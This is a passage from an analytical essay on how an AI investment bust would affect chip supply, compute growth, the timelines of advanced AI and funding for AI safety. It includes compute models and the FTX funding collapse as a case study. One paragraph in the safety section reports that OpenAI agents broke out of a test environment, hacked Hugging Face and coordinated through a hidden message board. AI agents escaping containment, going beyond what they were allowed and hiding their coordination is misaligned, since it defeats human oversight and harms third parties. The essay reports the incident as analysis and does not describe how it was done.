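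But AI chips rarely wear out that fast. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that one American computing centre replaced 0.36% of its A100 chips a year and 0.82% of its newer H100s. Google Cloud switched off its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, while they still worked.

Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. According to Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Blackwell chips answer users' requests four to five times faster than H100s, so an owner with limited power does better by replacing H100s even if they still work. In a bust there would be fewer new chips and more spare power, which would give owners reason to keep old chips longer. Assuming a five-year chip life is therefore probably too short for a bust, at least for chips that serve customers.

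Training chips seem to age faster. David Bader, an expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), estimated that a chip is good for training for 18 to 24 months and can then serve users for about five more years. If only chips bought in the past two years were fit for training, halving spending for a year would slow growth in the stock of training chips to just 23%. That is probably also too pessimistic, because a chip stops being competitive for training when rivals have better ones, and many rivals wouldn't have better ones in a bust.

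Investors argue about chip life because it affects reported profits. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, so a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported costs if the company assumes it will last four years and $5,000 if it assumes eight (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). The investor Michael Burry thinks big technology companies assume too long a life and will understate their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2025) reported that the research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated. If Burry is right, profits are lower than they look, which could help start a bust, but the accounting error itself would not reduce the number of chips in use.

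### Cheap chips after a crash

After a crash, owners could sell chips cheaply, perhaps for the "cents on the dollar" that Transformer mentions. These sales would not add to the world's stock of chips, but they could move chips to labs that wanted them for research.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that there would probably not be many buyers for used chips, because buyers also need power, cooling, networking and people who can run them. The companies that have all this are mostly the ones that would be trying to sell. With few buyers, prices would be low, which would hurt sellers but help a lab with cash.

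Rental prices for computing power would have to fall a long way to sustain the growth that labs are used to. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. On a flat budget, ordinary improvements in chips would give a lab 1.45 times as much computing power after a year. To reach four times, rental prices would also have to fall by about 64%. A fall that large is possible, but the lab would need another the next year to keep up.

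### From compute to capability

Whitfill and colleagues offer the clearest way to estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay advanced AI. They measure AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model starts with the idea that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, which is the compute used to train it (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's algorithms (A):

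Time horizon = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments. If E is the compute used for experiments, the rate of algorithmic progress is:

Growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

The λ measures how much more progress a lab gets from more experiments. The β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate that keeps the top and bottom of the fraction rising together. That happens when β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of E, so:

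Growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Finally, suppose that each 1% increase in effective compute raises the time horizon by γ%, and that training and experimental compute grow in step with a lab's total research compute. Then:

Growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so quadrupling counts as twice as much growth as doubling. Everything before the last term is constant, so if research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

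Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β, which makes the constant about 0.89. If research compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's total compute did, the time horizon should double roughly every seven months. That matches METR's measurement, which gives some support to these numbers, although other combinations would match it too.

### The test on two model families

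The model works only if γ stays the same as compute grows. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so differences in their time horizons should come almost entirely from compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

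One slope, fitted to 30 data points, explained about 91% of the variation within the groups. That rose to 95% after an adjustment for Meta having trained its models of every size on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use the extra compute in the largest ones.

The evidence is still thin. The line flattened a little at the top, and the time horizons for Qwen were inferred from scores on other tests. The experiment also doesn't test the other half of the model, the claim that algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues used their results to estimate the speed of algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year, with a plausible range of about 2 to 37.

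### What slower compute did to the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delayed the projected date when AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

The delay is longer for harder tasks because AI reaches them later. A milestone due in 2028 arrives before the slowdown has had much effect, but one due in 2030 is held back by several years of slower progress. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grew, which fitted their data slightly better, the delay to week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

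These dates are outdated because OpenAI added more than $250 billion to its compute plans between February and July 2026, and AI has progressed faster than the old trend. The forecast is more useful for showing that slower growth in spending, even without a fall in spending, could delay AI by years.

### A mild, a severe and a prolonged bust

In the model, if research compute grows at a fraction f of its usual rate for T years, AI makes f × T years' worth of progress in that time and ends up (1 − f) × T years behind. For example, if compute grows at half its usual rate for two years, AI makes one year's worth of progress, which is a one-year delay.

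The table applies this rule to three busts, using the chip figures above and assuming that research gets a constant share of the stock of chips. The 20% cut in the mild case is what Amazon would have to make if it could spend no more than its cash flow.

| Bust | Chip spending | f | T | Delay when the bust ends | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% lower for one year | 0.58 | 1 year | 5 months | 10 months |
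| Severe | 50% lower for two years | 0.39 | 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| Prolonged | 50% lower for four years | 0.38 | 4 years | 2.5 years | 3.1 years |

The figures in the last column are larger because, even if spending starts growing by 70% a year again after a bust, it does so from a lower level, and companies at first buy too few chips to bring the stock back to its usual growth rate. The figures would be smaller if spending rebounded further. But after the severe bust, spending would have to rise almost tenfold in one year to return to its old path, and chip factories could not meet that demand.

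The old path is also hard to believe. If the big technology firms' spending kept growing by 70% a year from $800 billion in 2026, it would reach $6.7 trillion in 2030. Forecasts of $5.8 trillion in total from 2025 to 2030 imply growth of about 15% a year after 2026. Measuring against 15% growth changes the results surprisingly little, giving eventual delays of about 9 months, 1.9 years and 2.4 years. The bust reduces the compute stock by less because there was less growth to lose, but the lost compute also takes longer to make up.

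The assumption about research's share matters more. Suppose a lab has been quadrupling its compute every year, and the world's stock then grows by only 42% a year for two years. If the lab's share of that stock stays the same, f is 0.25 and the lab falls 1.5 years behind. If the lab keeps increasing its share as fast as before, by taking over chips that others have given up, f is 0.6 and the lab falls only about 10 months behind. Google or Anthropic might manage this for a couple of years. OpenAI probably could not, because it would be running out of money.

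A lab could also lose research compute by moving chips from research to paying customers. If this cut its research compute by a quarter, the lab would lose about two and a half months of progress at its usual rate of growth.

### How lead times shift the delay

The compute stock would not slow down on the day of a crash, because it takes a long time to turn money into computing power. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a lab has to wait for each kind of expansion:

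| What the lab needs | Size of investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

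If a bust began in January 2027, many of the data centres started in 2025 and 2026 would still open, though some builders would run out of money before finishing. Companies could cancel chip orders sooner, so the compute stock might start growing more slowly about a year after the crash.

The length of the delay depends heavily on when a capability was due. If a severe bust started to slow compute in January 2028, AI due at the end of 2027 would arrive on time. AI due in the middle of 2028 would be about nine months late, and AI due at the end of 2028 would be more than 16 months late. The delay would approach two years for anything due in the 2030s.

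Lead times would slow AI even without a bust. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to them. Investors prefer to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times delay each later expansion. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as the trend suggested. That five-year delay is longer than any of the three busts above would cause.

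Epoch AI acknowledges that the waits could shrink. The lab xAI built a data centre with more than 100,000 chips in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Crews, transformers and half-finished sites may also be easier to get after a crash, which would speed up the recovery.

### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only limit on research, so their model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. They acknowledge that this assumption is debatable, and by late 2026 it looked like the model's weakest point.

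METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had access to the company's internal data, concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's compute was also growing very fast that year, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from chips.

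OpenAI's data are public but harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

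Automated research is one explanation, and another is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated ideas and used chips it already had. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is a measurement error, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. The seven-fold figure also covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

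If gw is right, OpenAI's experience suggests that a lab could keep making progress in a bust. GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training. When pretraining resumed, the company made up much of the progress it had missed within months. Researchers in a bust might likewise collect ideas to apply once they had more chips. But OpenAI's total compute was growing fourfold a year during its pretraining stall, so this doesn't show that a lab could do the same with a fixed number of chips.

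Adding researchers to the model helps show how automated research would affect the delay. Whitfill and colleagues do this in an appendix, where labour counts for about two-thirds of algorithmic progress and experiments for one-third. With OpenAI's staff growing by 60% a year, halving the growth of compute would cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%, so including human researchers changes the result very little.

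AI researchers could change the delay much more. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have increased the useful work of the company's researchers by far more, because research also needs compute. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report. The next table applies the model with tenfold growth a year and the old rate of progress set at 100.

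| Growth of research labour | Compute quadruples each year | Compute doubles each year | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% a year, from hiring | 100 | 57 | 14 |
| Tenfold a year, from AI | 155 | 112 | 69 |

If AI increased research labour tenfold every year, progress would be faster with compute doubling each year than it used to be with compute quadrupling. A bust would still cause a delay, because progress would have been even faster without it. Two years of compute growing at half its usual rate would delay progress by about 10 months with human researchers and under 7 months with AI researchers.

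The second row probably understates the delay a bust would cause. Labour cannot keep growing tenfold a year for long, and the AI systems doing the research also need chips. A lab short of compute would have to choose between running more of these systems and running the experiments they proposed. Cotra's own calculation gives labour and compute equal weight, which would make a shortage of chips hurt more. Faster research depends on better models, so a bust that delayed one model would also delay the research that model was going to do.

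Still, if AI is close to taking over research, a bust might come too late to cause much delay. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Most of the chips Anthropic will be using at that point already exist or are on order. A crash in early 2027 could delay Claude's takeover of research only if Anthropic could not pay for those chips, and it has enough money for several years.

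### How this compares with other guesses

Hardly any forecasts of advanced AI allow for a fall in investment, as Transformer points out, so there are few estimates of how long a bust would delay it. The guesses people have made range from a modest effect to a couple of years.

The 2024 guess of a couple of years' delay was for a 50% fall in AI share prices. It looks too high as an estimate of the fall's own effect, because companies can lose half their value without cutting their spending, as the Korean chipmakers did in 2026. But someone who saw share prices halve might also conclude that AI was less promising than it had seemed. That would be a good reason to expect advanced AI later, even though the bust had not caused the extra delay.

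People who expect a bust to have only modest effects usually think that very powerful AI is a few years away at most, or that Google and a few others would keep developing it despite a bust. The first belief matters more, because a severe bust that slowed compute growth from 2028 would do little to delay a system due in 2027 but could delay one due in 2032 much more.

The delay can also be estimated from training compute. On an optimistic view, the models of 2031 will use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as the best models of late 2025, and a bust might cut that to as little as a third. Reaching the optimistic figure would require compute to grow by a factor of 2.6 to 3 each year, and at that rate it takes about a year to make up a threefold shortfall. If spending had levelled off by then and compute was growing only because chips were improving by 45% a year, it would take three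 years.

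## Whether a bust would help or harm AI safety

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. A bust that delayed advanced AI by a year or two would give people more time for this work but would also take away some of its funding. A bust would probably help on balance if it slowed the growth of compute well before the most dangerous systems were due. A fall in share prices that left AI companies' spending intact would do harm, because safety groups would lose funding while AI kept improving.

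### What AI safety could gain

The main benefit of a bust would be extra time for safety research. Researchers don't yet know how to make sure that AI systems far more capable than people would do what people want, and a severe bust might give them almost two more years to find out. They could lose part of that time if labs saved up ideas during the slump and then applied them all at once, as OpenAI may have done with pretraining.

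Labs might also feel less pressure to release models quickly. A lab that no longer had to justify a trillion-dollar valuation to investors who reward growth might test its models for longer. But a lab short of cash would be more likely to hurry. Anthropic's customers want its newest models, for example, so delaying a release by three months for more testing would lose it sales when it most needed the money.

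After an investment bust, AI companies would have less to spend on politics, though politics is cheap by their standards. Leading the Future, a group backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. The big technology firms spend that much on data centres in less than an hour and a half. Some of the industry's money supports regulation. Canelakes (2026) reports in *Voluntary, revocable* that Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

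Companies in trouble need help, which gives governments more power over them. Banks that took public money in 2008 and 2009 had to accept limits on executive pay, and a lab asking for a loan guarantee could hardly refuse outside testing of its models. Some campaigners who want to stop the race to advanced AI hope to use a bust to make weakened companies liable for harm and to enforce privacy and copyright law against them. However, governments usually want companies to build and hire during a slump. In November 2026, with AI shares well below their peak, the Senate voted to speed up permits for data centres.

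Crashes have sometimes led to lasting regulation. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, told Transformer that good things can come out of even the worst downturns, and pointed to the guardrails that Franklin Roosevelt created after the Great Depression. In 1933 Congress required companies to disclose their finances to investors, and in 1934 it set up the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress also passed a stricter accounting law in July 2002, days after WorldCom went bankrupt.

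But those laws dealt with what had gone wrong in the crash, mostly companies misleading investors. After an AI bust, lawmakers would probably focus on hidden debt and vendor financing, and rules on those would not stop a model from deceiving its users. Roosevelt's first financial laws also came more than three years after the October 1929 crash, and a severe bust would probably delay advanced AI by less than that.

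Cheaper compute would help researchers outside the labs, though perhaps not much. A safety group that gets $10 million a year in grants and spends $3 million of it on compute would save $1.5 million if rents fell by half, but would lose $2 million if its grants fell by 20%. Cheaper compute would also help people trying to make AI more powerful. Many safety experiments also need access to a lab's best models and internal records, which outsiders can't rent.

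### What AI safety could lose

Benjamin Todd warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares would delay advanced AI only modestly but could do wider damage to AI safety. Donors would have less money, and the public might decide that people who had warned about AI had fallen for a bubble. New laws would be harder to pass for some years. Projects would close, which would hurt morale and lead to more quarrels. Todd did not think this public reaction would be rational, and said a halving of share prices would hardly change his view of how much funding AI safety should get.

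*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a late-2025 essay on LessWrong, makes a similar prediction. (LLMs are large language models, and alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) The author expects many funders to leave the field after a crash and talented young people to avoid it, because companies such as OpenAI had used talk of danger to excite investors. The essay recommends drawing attention to harm AI already does, such as manipulating vulnerable users, and working more closely with researchers on AI ethics.

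The essay also sees a large benefit, arguing that if language models are a bubble, they are not the route to AI as capable as people, so there is more time to prepare. This doesn't follow. The same essay explains how AI could transform the economy while its makers lose money, because rivals can offer open models only months behind the best. Investors would then lose a fortune while the technology kept becoming more dangerous.

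Safety advocates had better evidence in 2026 than when the essay appeared. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents had coordinated through a hidden message board, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Legislators could take such an incident seriously even if share prices fell, but in a recession they would have less time for it because voters would care more about jobs.

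Labs might cut their safety teams to save money. When Microsoft laid off 10,000 people in 2023, it dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team, though it kept a separate office that sets its AI rules. But dismissing safety researchers would save little. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, together cost about $32 million in 2023. These teams have grown since, but their salaries must still be tiny compared with what a lab spends on compute.

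In a bust, labs would be more tempted to cut safety researchers' compute, because they could sell it to customers instead. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Even though AI investment was booming, the team reportedly got far less than that before OpenAI disbanded it in 2024.

A bust would probably leave fewer frontier labs. Three labs could agree on a safety rule more easily than six, and regulators would have fewer companies to watch. But the survivors would be the labs with the most cash or the richest parent companies, which may not be the most careful. If leadership shifted to China, American rules would cover less of the frontier. The riskiest time might be just before a lab failed, when its managers had little left to lose and a rushed release might save the company.

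### What happened when FTX collapsed

Safety groups already lost a major donor in a crash when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of AI safety. In February 2022, FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by September.

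McAleese estimates that about $32 million of the Future Fund's grants went to AI safety between February and August 2022. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023. Some of the $32 million may never have been paid out, and the bankruptcy process forced many groups to return grants they had received in FTX's last three months.

People had expected much more money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) estimates that work on humanity's long-term future as a whole may have lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year in expected funding. If the Future Fund had grown to $1 billion a year and kept giving a fifth of its money to AI safety, the field would have received $200 million a year from it alone.

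FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, far more than it gave to safety research. Anthropic kept that money when FTX went bankrupt, because FTX's administrators sold the shares to other investors. Safety groups that depended on annual grants had no such protection.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it paused most new grants for AI safety and related work because it expected many of FTX's grantees to apply for help. It also had less to give, partly because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, had fallen.

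Open Philanthropy's pause on most new longtermist funding commitments lasted less than two months, but its standard for grants was higher afterwards. According to *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, about 40% of the money it had granted over the previous 18 months would have met the new standard outright, and about 70% would have met it under some conditions. Open Philanthropy still expected its total spending in these areas to stay level or rise, because good projects that had lost their funding were now applying to it.

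Small projects were short of money for longer. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, and in September 2023 it needed about $450,000 a month more than it had, Skoglund and Jona reported. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with about $5 million to give away, received about 600 applications. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, cited the change in funding as one of three reasons for shutting down.

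In July 2023 McAleese projected that the main funders linked to effective altruism would give AI safety about 30% less that year than in 2022. Skoglund and Jona thought the projection left out some of Open Philanthropy's grants, but agreed that giving had probably fallen.

New money appeared within months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $18 million in 2022 and expected to give at least $30 million in 2023. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. By 2025 the main charitable funders were giving AI safety roughly $550 million a year, several times as much as in 2023.

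AI safety recovered from FTX's bankruptcy during an AI boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the excitement that followed brought new donors and government attention. After an AI bust, public interest and most technology fortunes would be shrinking, so replacement money would probably take longer to arrive.

### How much safety money depends on AI shares

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gave AI safety roughly $400 million that year, about 70% of the total from the main charitable funders. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that outside watchdogs such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Redwood helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face breach, and it had received a $36.6 million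 grant from Coefficient the previous November.

Most of Coefficient's money has come from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2022 Open Philanthropy said that Meta shares were a smaller part of their wealth than people assumed. The couple also invested early in Anthropic, but moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). An AI crash would probably reduce the value of both holdings.

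A foundation can keep its grants steady for a while after a crash. Open Philanthropy calculated that a fund earning 5% a year after inflation could spend about 8% of its starting capital every year for 20 years. If a crash halved that capital at the start, the same annual spending would exhaust the fund in less than eight years. Good Ventures could therefore maintain its grants through a two-year bust, but when markets fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants within weeks.

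Anthropic's wealth could soon matter more than the Facebook fortune. The company has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November 2026 share price. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic matches each one with up to three more. Canelakes put the total at about $144 billion. The seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth about $112 billion at the flotation price, but the prospectus calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

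Hardly any of this money has reached AI safety yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until November. A crash before those dates would shrink the donations.

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety, since many donors care more about global health or other causes. Suppose a tenth of the $144 billion goes to AI safety and donors spend 10% of that each year. The field would get $1.4 billion a year, more than twice what the main funders gave in 2025. If Anthropic's shares fell by 75%, as Meta's did in 2021 and 2022, the field would get about $360 million a year, which would still be a large addition to its budget. Groups that had hired staff expecting $1.4 billion a year would be in the most trouble, like some FTX grantees that had relied on promised money.

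Donations already received should be safer from clawbacks than FTX's were. Jeff Kaufman, a researcher who gives to similar causes, told Transformer that courts would have no reason to take back gifts of honestly earned shares, even if the whole industry collapsed (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*).

The OpenAI Foundation is another large donor whose wealth would fall in a bust. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, though only part of that is for AI safety. TNW warns that money for checking AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations, so a crash would reduce it just as the need for checking grew.

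Some donors hold AI shares as a "mission hedge". They expect the shares to be worth most if AI advances quickly, when safety work will need the most money. For example, a donor with $100 million of AI shares might have $300 million if AI surges ahead and $30 million if it stalls. The strategy works if the shares crash because AI has stalled, but not if they crash because lenders panic while models keep improving. The donor would then have only $30 million, with dangerous AI as close as before.

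Relying on fortunes made from AI to fund safety work also creates conflicts of interest. A donor whose giving depends on Anthropic's share price may hesitate to fund people who want to stop Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of neglecting her group to protect the company. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. A crash would reduce funding for the field, but it would also make the field somewhat less dependent on the companies it is supposed to watch.

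### How the answer changes with the trigger and the delay

A rough calculation compares the time a bust would add with the safety work that would be lost. Suppose a severe bust begins in January 2027 and slows the growth of compute from January 2028. Safety work slows by 30% for two years from the start of the bust, in line with McAleese's disputed estimate for 2023. The last two columns show the safety work done before dangerous systems arrive, in years of work at today's pace.

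| When dangerous systems are due without a bust | Delay | Safety work without a bust | Safety work with a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | None | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| Mid-2028 | 9 months | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |
| End of 2028 | 16 months | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| End of 2028, if only share prices fall | None | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |

The bust does harm if dangerous systems are due within a year, because it comes too late to delay them but still reduces safety work. It helps if they are due later, unless safety work falls too far. For systems due at the end of 2028, safety work would have to fall by two-thirds for two years to cancel out the extra time. For systems due in mid-2028, a fall of a little over a third would be enough.

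Safety work would probably fall by less than its funding at first, since researchers can draw on savings and the labs do much of the work themselves. The calculation also leaves out politics, which needs longer delays than research does. Congress passed its main banking reform 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. A five-month delay would help little unless lawmakers had already drafted a bill, but two years might be enough.

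A fall in AI companies' share prices without a cut in their spending is the worst case for safety. In a repeat of 2026, when the largest companies kept their spending plans as their shares fell, donors could lose a great deal of money without researchers gaining any time.

A credit crunch would be better for AI safety if it lasted. It would hold back data centres due in 2028 and later, and the public might see it as a debt problem, which would do less damage to the reputation of people who had warned about AI. The main danger would be a lab like OpenAI running short of cash while its models were still improving quickly.

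A revenue shortfall would affect the labs sooner. They would shift from research to products, which should slow progress towards the most dangerous systems, but they would also have more reason to take compute from safety researchers and release products early. If they kept their safety teams, the benefits of the slowdown would probably outweigh these risks.

A technical stall would do the most damage to the field's reputation, because AI would have failed to do what many safety advocates had predicted. Some critics within effective altruism would welcome that, since they think the movement has bet too heavily on advanced AI arriving soon. The danger would also be further away, so losing some funding would do less harm. But most of the extra time would come from the stall, with or without a bust. If researchers later found a way past the stall, as they did with neural networks after the AI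 winters, far fewer people might be working on safety than now.
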